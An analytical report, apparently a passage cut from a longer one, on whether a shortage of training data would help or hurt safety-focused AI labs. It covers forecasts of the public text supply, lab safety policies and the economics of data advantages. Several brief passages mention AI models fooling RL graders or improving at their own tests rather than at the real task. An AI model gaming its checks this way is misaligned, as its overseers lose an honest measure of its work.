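# How a Shortage of Training Data Would Change the Competitive Position of Safety-Focused AI Labs

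## What a data bottleneck is and which labs count as safety-focused

AI companies build their models from computing power (compute), research and data. Compute gets most of the attention because it costs the most and governments can count chips. Data is harder to track from outside because companies disclose little about what they train on, and a growing share of it comes from private sources such as users' conversations, hired experts and other firms' records. If good data became harder to get than compute, the companies with the best access to it would gain ground, and they might not be the ones with the most chips.

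Some developers have also accepted safety rules that slow them down or limit what data they may collect. If data runs short, those rules might make them fall behind the leaders. The rules might also help them, if customers and data owners prefer companies they trust. The outcome affects which safety practices the rest of the industry copies and what governments can do to influence AI development.

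### How labs build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training one takes several stages, and each stage needs a different kind of data.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers collect a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and split it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because predicting the next line of a proof takes some grasp of the proof. Pretraining can use so much text of such uneven quality because nobody has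 to label it.

A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on demonstrations, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. The more valuable ones record every step of a task as well as its result. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives examples of who now produces these demonstrations: OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and data-labelling companies like Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed specialists.

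In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer must supply an RL environment, which is a simulated workspace with a task and an automatic grader. A typical environment holds a piece of software with a missing feature and tests that pass only when the feature works. Forethought notes that the startup Mechanize builds environments out of real software systems. The model generates its own attempts, so RL can lead it to solutions better than any that people wrote down. The hard part is finding a task worth learning from and a grader that the model cannot fool.

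Most labs also train on feedback, such as a person's choice between two answers. So "data" covers text, demonstrations, graded tasks and judgements, and a lab may have plenty of one and almost none of another.

### What a data bottleneck is

A lab faces a data bottleneck when spending money on more or better training data would improve its models more than spending the same amount on compute or research. For example, data is the bottleneck if buying ten million dollars' worth of data would improve the lab's next model more than buying ten million dollars' worth of chips.

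A lab that could buy such data without limit would keep buying until the advantage disappeared. A lasting bottleneck therefore implies an obstacle other than price. The data may not exist yet, it may take months to record, or its owner may refuse to sell it. A bottleneck is also specific to a lab, a date and a task. A company may be short of data on accounting work while compute limits everything else it does.

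People often confuse a data bottleneck with the claim that AI labs have used up the internet. That claim concerns the stock of public text, for which researchers have published estimates, and it can be true without a bottleneck in the sense above. Forethought thinks that limited high-quality internet data did hold back progress in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it. Yet the overall pace kept up because labs had new techniques, such as RL, to spend money on. A lab can also face a bottleneck before it runs out of public text. It might have billions of unused web pages left but no recording of how an accountant closes a company's books.

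A data bottleneck is also different from a shortage of compute, although the two interact. Researchers can run any number of experiments on one dataset, so, as Forethought points out, running more experiments takes more chips but not more data. Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, which use more of both. Forethought classes the resulting limit as one of compute, because it would arise however much data labs had. Labs can also use compute to make some of the data they lack, since a model that spends a long time thinking about a problem may write a better demonstration than any it saw in training. But training on twice as much text takes about twice as much compute, so new text does little for a lab with no spare chips.

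Forethought's essay, which credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley, separates three kinds of shortage:

- Quantity: the lab needs more of a sort of data it already has. It has a set of RL coding environments, say, and wants many more at the same level of difficulty.
- Quality: the lab has data on the right skill, but the data demonstrates too little of it. Expert-written, step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would fix a training set full of mediocre ones.
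- Coverage: the lab has no data on the task at all. Forethought's example is the operation of machines in a factory.

These categories can overlap in practice. A lab that says it needs "more coding environments" has a quantity problem if the old difficulty still teaches the model something, and a quality problem if the model already solves everything at that level. But the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Getting more of the same data may require only a larger search or a larger order from a contractor. Getting better data requires filtering, or people who are very good at the task. Filling gaps in coverage often requires recording work where it happens, with the consent of whoever runs the place. Forethought mentions AI research as a possible case because code is abundant but very little data demonstrates good research taste. Filling that gap could involve recording researchers'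 screens.

### Which labs count as safety-focused

In this report, a safety-focused lab is an AI developer that has publicly and voluntarily accepted safety practices that reduce its speed, revenue or data. A safety practice is a concrete measure such as pre-release testing, monitoring for misuse, staged release or a rule for delaying training. A reputation for safety or a mission statement is not enough. The definition requires a burden because the question is whether labs that accept one for safety's sake would gain or lose from a data shortage. Restrictions that a government imposes on every developer do not count, because they do not distinguish one lab from another.

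Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits best, though its promises are weaker than they were. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, explains that this meant Anthropic would pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next capability level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional pledge.

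Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July 8. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does commit to keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will submit a report to outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has doubled the pace of progress.

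Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will hold back development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety standard, delaying if necessary. Many people would call a third case most likely, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

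Anthropic's recent conduct goes further than the text. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph, in which Amodei gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) as the main reasons. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to alignment and related projects. Both steps slow Anthropic down, and Amodei says no incident forced them. But Anthropic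 can reverse either one, so they are evidence of its present priorities more than of a lasting constraint.

Safe Superintelligence has the least explicit safety commitments of these labs, despite its name. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its public statement, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The statement lists no tests, thresholds or rule for stopping. The company had no product as of November 25, 2026. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found no model or paper either, after about $8 billion of fundraising, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July. FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement before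 the end of the year at 3%.

Safe Superintelligence's refusal to sell anything is arguably a costly safety practice, since it gives up revenue and all the data that users would have produced. The company says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. But it also presents the choice as a way to avoid distraction, and Sutskever softened it in a July interview, saying that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. Safe Superintelligence is a marginal case under the definition above, but it is still useful because a lab without users has to get all its data some other way.

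OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Each names dangerous capabilities to test for and safeguards to apply when a model reaches them. Both companies have therefore publicly accepted safety practices, but it is unclear how much they sacrifice to follow them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in.

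OpenAI's record shows why it matters whether a lab chose a safety practice itself. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" in the summer of 2026 because the US government had asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models. A year before the GPT-5.6 release, however, OpenAI made a small but real sacrifice on its own initiative by postponing an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for extra safety tests. I would not call any of these four labs indifferent to safety. The definition ranks them by degree more than it divides them cleanly, with Anthropic at the top on the evidence of late 2026.

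The safety-focused label is disputed even for Anthropic, partly because the company has been accused of breaking promises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite of the policy, lists a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. Anthropic responds that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The employee who led the rewrite adds, in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The employee also concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

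The other complaint is that Anthropic speeds up the race it warns about. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it demonstrates responsible practices and uses market-like forces to get the rest of the industry to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to run this race to the top, and so pushes others to do both. He also considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. In his view, Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term disadvantages to do the right thing, and sometimes does not.

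Neither complaint removes Anthropic from the category, since a lab can make real sacrifices for safety and still do harm on balance. But they limit the conclusions one can draw from the category. Most of the evidence about how safety-focused labs fare concerns one company, which is also among the strongest competitors in the market.

### The argument in five premises

The case that a data shortage would change the position of these labs, and through them the course of AI safety, rests on five premises:

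1. High-quality data becomes the scarce input to AI progress.
2. Companies hold that data unevenly, and rivals cannot easily copy it.
3. Safety-focused labs have different access to it from their rivals.
4. A lab's market position affects how far its safety practices spread.
5. A shift from compute to data as the scarce input changes what regulators can use to influence developers.

Premises 1 and 2 together would make data a source of competitive advantage. If data is scarce but every lab can buy the same data from the same contractors, the shortage slows all of them without changing their ranking. Premise 3 links the advantage to safety but doesn't specify whether a safety focus helps or hurts. A lab that promises to delete its customers' data loses training material, but the trust it earns may bring in material that other labs cannot get.

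Premise 4 is about influence, which a lab could keep even after losing half its customers if rivals or legislators copied its practices. GovAI notes that company frameworks of this kind have already been a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The argument for premise 5 starts from the first premise alone. If data matters more and chips matter less, controls on chips become somewhat less effective, whichever lab is ahead.

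## Whether high-quality data is now the scarce input

Premise 1 is that high-quality data becomes the scarce input to AI progress. The best-known evidence is a forecast from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality public text by 2024. In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of that supply from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion and moved the most likely date to 2028.

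### How much public text there is

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web. They estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on the average page and about four bytes to a token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. All three numbers are uncertain, so they gave each one a range and simulated the result. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1,200 billion.

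Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted the total of 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition. A lot of web text is too poor to help a model, and earlier filtering experiments suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it (after removing duplicates) without much loss of performance. Models can also keep learning from text they have already read, although each pass teaches them less. Other researchers had found that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size, but Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5 times because the upper end would take an impractical number of passes. For example, keeping 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives roughly 300 trillion. The published estimate has a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

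These adjustments also explain why the 2022 forecast put the data shortage too early. It assumed that about half of all good text would come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections, and there are far more web pages.

For the demand side, the team looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.9 to 3.0. As a check, they also projected demand from compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token it reads, and a given amount of compute goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If *C* is the number of operations and *D* the number of tokens, this gives

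*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

Data needs grow with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which the team expected around 2028, would need about 400 trillion tokens.

The simpler projection is easy to reproduce. The largest training sets with a known size in 2024 held between 10 and 15 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Growing 2.4 times a year, they would reach these sizes:

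| Year | Starting from 10 trillion tokens | Starting from 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 15 trillion |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 36 trillion |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 86 trillion |
| 2027 | 138 trillion | 207 trillion |
| 2028 | 332 trillion | 498 trillion |

Counting from the middle of 2024, the larger starting point reaches 300 trillion after 3.4 years, in late 2027, and the smaller one after 3.9 years, in 2028. At this growth rate, even a stock ten times larger would last only 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues similarly found that adding private text from social media and messaging apps delayed the date by only about a year and a half. They doubted that labs could use that text, for reasons of privacy, quality and divided ownership.

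Their overall 80% interval ran from 2026 to 2032, assuming that developers would choose the mix of model size and data that makes best use of their compute. Many instead train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. In the team's projections, doing this moderately moved the date up to 2027, and doing it to an extreme moved it up to 2025.

### What has happened since the forecast

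The leading labs disclose so little that outsiders cannot tell how much of the available data they have used. The public evidence does not show models improving steadily with more pretraining data. The news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers attributed this to a lack of algorithmic improvements. OpenAI, by contrast, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. For 18 months its gains came from post-training, meaning every stage after pretraining, and mainly from RL.

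Progress sped up anyway. The top score on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models use RL to learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

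So a shortage of new public text, if there was one, did not slow AI down overall. Pretraining also appears to have kept improving models. SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs during the same period, and that OpenAI had since fixed its own pretraining problems. Amodei treats a six-week delay in Anthropic's next pretraining run as significant, which also suggests that pretraining still matters, but this is weak evidence because he has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice. None of these reports can separate the effect of more text from that of better text or more compute, because labs change all three at once.

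### The case that data is now scarce

Will Depue, an AI researcher, argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that labs have entered a "data-limited regime". He describes the internet as a one-time subsidy because people spent decades putting books, code and discussions online without meaning to create a training set, and labs have now used most of what is useful. RL gave labs a reprieve because it could use math and coding problems with checkable answers, which were also available online. Depue thinks the hard problems are running out too.

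His main evidence is his finding that models nearly always underperform in fields where little data has reached the web because it is private, expensive, undigitised or nonexistent. He believes that today's methods would make models as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if the data were as plentiful. He also argues that more efficient algorithms cannot make up for information that nobody has written down.

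The pattern is real, but it has more than one possible explanation. Code is plentiful online and easy to grade, since a program can test it within seconds. Legal advice is neither plentiful online nor easy to grade. A model's weakness at legal work could therefore come from missing data, the lack of a reliable grader, or both, and Depue gives no experiment that separates these causes.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to think the data itself matters. For most tasks, he argues, the web holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the task step by step. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares training on descriptions of a task to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. That would explain why a model trained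 on thousands of pages about negotiation can still negotiate badly.

Forethought makes a more modest claim about pretraining, that limits on both the quantity and the quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger runs. It gives no measurements, and the author says the essay did not focus on this stage of AI progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel's podcast team, measures the effect of data quality. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team took an openly published recipe for building a model and a public text dataset, then trained small models on many combinations of the two. They measured how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The team reports that six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest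 recipe and the newest data together cut it by a factor of about 15, not the 44 that multiplying the two savings would give.

This shows that better text can help a great deal, but the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model. The team suspects that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the text collections were also subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better filtering of that archive uses up a fixed supply, so these gains cannot continue at the same rate unless labs find or make new text.

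Reinforcement learning may have moved the data shortage to post-training rather than ending it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) argues that OpenAI scaled post-training for GPT-5 as far as it could, and that data was one of several limits. By its account, going further would have required more compute or time for experiments, or more post-training data, than the company had.

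### How labs could need less data

A lab can keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could deliver gains equal to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before they levelled off. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a hundredfold increase would take just under three years, so a lab that ran out of public text in 2028 might not see its gains level off until about 2031. Such models would cost more to run because they are larger than they need to be.

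Better algorithms could also reduce the need for data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 every year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho admits that the underlying estimates are poor, because companies disclose little about their training runs.

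Such figures measure savings in compute, not data, though people often cite them as evidence against a data shortage. Villalobos and colleagues assumed slower progress, about 2.5 times a year, which is close to the rate at which training sets were growing. If all of that progress let models learn the same amount from less text, it would roughly cancel the growth in demand for data, but they did not know how much of it did. Ho thinks most of the measured progress may come from better data. If so, a lab that needs a tenth of the compute because it has better data has become more dependent on good data, and the figures partly support the claim that data is short.

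The larger hope is a learning method that needs far less data than today's. Forethought estimates that current language models learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Human learning therefore shows that a much more efficient method is possible, but researchers may not find one soon unless AI systems do the searching.

### Whether data limits would stop AI from accelerating AI research

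If AI systems could do AI research as well as people, they would build better systems that do better research, and progress might accelerate even without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought concludes that data limits would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

One reason for the slowdown is that little has been written about new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code, as well as the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invented a replacement, the next model would have only a few write-ups to learn from, and might be worse at using the new technique than the old one. AI systems could write the missing tutorials and examples, but this would take compute. Forethought also expects data quality to become harder to improve once models surpass the best human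 experts, because there will be no better human work to learn from.

Forethought argues that data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, going from human-level AI to a somewhat superhuman system takes 4 months, and reaching superintelligence takes 1 month more. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data limits made the whole process take more than twice as long.

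The arithmetic depends on data problems slowing both steps equally. In the same example, progress would stop accelerating if they slowed the second step at least four times as much as the first. Forethought expects an equal slowdown because neither step could draw on human-made data. That is plausible once human data has become useless, but less clear during the transition, when the data loses relevance gradually and the slowdown could grow from one step to the next.

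Forethought expects the AI researchers to discover a learning method about as efficient as a person's, and expects a good general method to carry over to practical work in the rest of the economy. The AlphaZero method, for example, can learn either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Collecting the data would then be quick. If 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens, four months would produce about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

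Reed objects that greater efficiency does not help where the relevant data does not exist. He thinks simulation would not supply that data either, because AI systems inside a data centre could not judge success at work they do not yet understand. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. If grading is that unreliable for code, an isolated system training itself to run a company would probably get better at its own test instead of at the job. Some information, such as which product customers will buy, also does not exist until people make choices. Reed concludes that AI would need slow, costly practice in the real economy.

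Forethought answers that researchers can develop a learning method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different tasks, including a few real ones. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, but that learning also turned out to work for mathematics. Reed replies that evolution had a rich set of real problems to select on, while a lab may not. They disagree about whether a lab can recognise a better learning method by testing it only on tasks the lab knows how to grade.

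Reed's objection seems stronger against rapid automation of the whole economy than against acceleration of AI research. A lab does AI research itself, so it can watch its systems fail at the real task and correct them. But Reed told the news site Transformer that even in AI research, many skills have left no usable record, including experimental design, running huge computing clusters and making the chips. He thinks gathering data on these skills and learning to use it could add several years to the process. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Transformer concludes that the two camps disagree mainly about timing, since both expect AI to get there eventually.

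### Which kind of shortage the evidence supports

The evidence is weakest for a general shortage in the quantity of data. Labs made faster progress during the years when text was supposed to become scarce, and they can still filter, repeat or reuse what they have. Particular languages may be exceptions. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content. That would be under 7 trillion of the indexed web's estimated 510 trillion tokens before any filtering, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. Chinese models can also learn from English text, so the gap matters most for knowledge that exists only in Chinese.

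The evidence is better for a shortage of high-quality data. The small-scale experiment shows how valuable good text can be, and Ho's interpretation of software progress supports the same conclusion. But labs have shown that they can use RL to make their own high-quality data in fields with a reliable grader, such as mathematics and programming.

The shortage of coverage is the best supported. Depue and Reed both make it central to their arguments, and Forethought, which doubts that data will stop progress, still thinks that automating AI research may require building data for most parts of a researcher's work. The evidence is mostly that models do some tasks much better than others, which falls short of proof. It also doesn't show that data has overtaken compute as the main limit on AI as a whole. Villalobos and colleagues expected labs to spend more on data than on compute if that happened,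 but labs still spend several times more on compute.

However, low spending is a poor guide to coverage, because labs cannot immediately buy records that nobody has made or that a firm withholds for competitive advantage.

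## When data gives a company a lasting lead

The argument's second premise is that some companies hold more of the scarce data than others, and rivals cannot easily copy it. Before ChatGPT existed, economists studied when such data gives a company a lasting lead, mostly for companies like Google and Netflix, which use customers' data to improve their products.

### Why scarcity alone gives nobody an advantage

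Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Chips are rival, because a chip cannot train two labs' models at the same time. Data is non-rival, because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once, as Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Some data, such as a hospital's patient records, is excludable. Public web pages mostly are not, since anyone who can read a page can usually copy it.

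If chips run short, every chip one lab buys is a chip its rivals cannot have, so the shortage itself can decide who leads. The same data can be sold to several labs, so a data shortage need not favor any of them. Suppose three labs have used up the public web, and a contractor writes 10,000 expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. If the contractor sells them to all three, each lab improves by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If one lab buys exclusive rights, it gains a lead that lasts until a rival commissions its own set.

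Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because they fear a competitor would use it to displace them, even though society would gain if more firms used it. This could explain why some records stay off the market at almost any price. But firms that hoard data give up sales, and the same data can be sold many times. A publisher or hospital that does not compete with AI labs therefore has less reason to refuse to sell than a software company that does.

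### How customers' data could build a lead

The most discussed kind of exclusive data comes from a company's own customers. In a data flywheel, users produce data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. Google Maps is the standard example. More drivers improve its traffic predictions, which attract more drivers.

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, built a mathematical model of when this loop keeps a leader ahead. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price over many periods. A product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer, where *s* is its value without any customer data and *f*(*N*), the company's learning curve, is the value added by learning from *N* past periods of sales. Customers choose the better deal, so one company wins all of them in each period. A company may sell at a loss to win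 customers whose data will improve its product later.

The entrant wins if

*s*ₑ − *s*ᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) × (*d*₀ + δ*d*₁ + δ²*d*₂ + …)

The left side is the entrant's advantage before any learning. On the right, *d*₀ is the incumbent's present lead in learning value, *d*₁ is the lead it would have one period from now if each company kept winning customers, and so on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the companies care about the future. The right side is therefore a weighted average of the incumbent's present and future leads.

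So the company that starts with more data will not necessarily win. If the entrant has a better algorithm and will eventually learn more from its customers than the incumbent can, it may overtake the incumbent by charging less at first. If the two companies' learning curves are identical, the incumbent's extra data gives it an advantage, which grows with each period it wins until it has nothing more to learn.

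Hagiu and Wright distinguish two ways of learning. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, as with traffic predictions. In within-user learning, it improves the product only for that customer, as when a smart thermostat learns when a household wants the heating on. Within-user learning makes customers reluctant to leave, since they would lose the customisation, but it gives the company no edge in attracting new ones. Within-user learning is also less profitable for the winner, because customers who expect to become tied to a product demand a lower price to start using it.

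A company is best protected when its product improves by learning both from all its customers and from each customer's own use. Customers then want to pick the product that others will pick, because it will improve fastest and they would lose their own customisation if they switched later. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine benefits from this, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free.

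AI assistants can also combine within-user and across-user learning. Remembering a user's projects is within-user learning, and training the next model on millions of users' corrections is across-user learning. A lab that remembers a customer's preferences but promises not to train on the conversations gives up across-user learning.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies another kind of flywheel, which forms when a business such as the code editor Cursor builds products on a lab's model. As the business works with one family of models, its engineers learn where the models fail and how to adapt them, which makes the next version cheaper to adapt than a competitor's model. The lab can keep the customer this way without receiving any of its data, so even a lab with very strict privacy promises could benefit. But the paper also finds that the customer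 is harder to keep if its engineers can apply what they learned to another company's model.

### Two labs, one with ten times the users

Whether a data lead lasts depends largely on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose Lab A has 100 million users, Lab B has 10 million, and every user supplies the same amount of data each year. Let *N* be the data a lab has collected, in millions of user-years, and measure the value of learning in points. A curve such as 10*N* / (*N* + 1) flattens early, approaching 10 points but never exceeding them. A curve such as *N* / 10 keeps rising, and every user-year adds as much value as the first. Lab A gets about 10 points in the first year on either curve.

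| Year | Flattening curve: Lab A | Lab B | Gap | Rising curve: Lab A | Lab B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 9.09 | 0.81 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9.95 | 9.52 | 0.43 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 9.97 | 9.68 | 0.29 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

On the flattening curve, Lab B can overtake Lab A by making its product one point better in another way, such as with more compute or a better interface. On the rising curve, Lab B is 9 points behind after a year and 27 behind after three. In practice, Lab A's lead on the rising curve would be larger than in this example, which keeps the number of users fixed. Some of Lab B's users would switch to the better product, and Lab A would get their future data.

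*Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright's plain-language version of their work, uses thermostats as an example of a product for which the value of more data levels off. Thermostats learn a household's habits so quickly that Nest, which made the first smart one, now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. TikTok's recommendations are closer to the case where more data keeps adding value, and rivals have no good substitute for its data on what users like.

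The gains from additional training text for language models seem to shrink slowly. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) uses an estimate that a language model's error is proportional to *N*^−0.34, where *N* is the amount of training data. Ten times as much data then cuts the error to about 46% of its previous level. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by the same proportion, which is a smaller reduction.

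But customers pay for what a model can do for them, and a small gain in accuracy may be worth a lot. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, which reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99.99%. Those last few points determine whether people will trust the system with their lives. AI agents may be similar. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. If usage data supplies those last improvements, a lead in usage could be worth much more than one would guess from the accuracy curve.

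Some learning curves also start flat, because a company needs a minimum amount of data before it can learn anything useful. Hagiu and Wright find that if neither company has reached that minimum, a technique that lowers it for everyone helps the leader, which is closer to reaching it. Once both are past it, a technique that lets them finish learning sooner helps the follower, because the leader has less time to profit from being ahead. A more data-efficient way of training AI might therefore help the leader in factory work, where hardly anyone has useful data, and help followers in programming.

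### What wears a data lead away

Even if more data keeps improving a company's product, the company is not protected if that data is easy to replace. Substitutes can appear quickly, as they did in speech recognition. Dragon, once the most popular dictation program, had to learn each user's voice, which gave users a reason to stay. Researchers then used existing collections of recordings to train systems that understood new speakers with little or no practice, and many companies could offer good transcription. General-purpose language models may similarly replace the data that firms spent years collecting for one narrow task.

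Data also loses value with age. Conversations with a 2023 chatbot are probably of little use to a lab learning to supervise an agent that works on its own for a day. Records of rare failures are the exception, because they stay useful for as long as those failures can recur.

A large dataset may also be the wrong one. When an interviewer asked whether Google threatened x.ai, a startup whose software agent scheduled meetings by email, its founder replied that Google had no relevant data at all. Google had an enormous quantity of emails and calendars, but no coverage of how people reply to a software agent that is negotiating a meeting time.

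Finally, a company can lose the advantage its data gave it even if it keeps the data secret. Rivals can copy visible features without the data behind them, or train their own models on the outputs of the company's model, which is known as distillation.

### When the leader follows a stricter safety standard

Hagiu and Wright assume that companies care only about making the most attractive product. Jagadeesan and colleagues study a market where unsafe behaviour also damages a company's reputation, and where the incumbent must meet a stricter safety standard than the entrant. They ask how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance.

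In this model, every training example has two possible answers, one best for performance and one best for safety. For example, a helpful answer to a request for dangerous information differs from a safe one. Each company labels a share α of its examples with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer, then fits a linear regression to them. A linear regression is far simpler than a language model, but its error falls with more data in a similar way.

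Let *L* measure how far apart the two kinds of answer are. With unlimited data, the trained model ends up between them, with a performance error of (1 − α)²*L* and a safety error of α²*L*. If the incumbent must keep its safety error at or below a limit τ, it can set α no higher than √(τ/*L*). That leaves a performance error of

*G* = (√*L* − √τ)²

This error comes from the answers the company chose to teach, so more data cannot remove it. An entrant with no safety limit can label everything for performance, so its error falls towards zero as it collects more data. The entrant matches the incumbent with roughly *G*^(−1/0.34) examples. That number is finite even if the incumbent has infinite data, which is the paper's central result.

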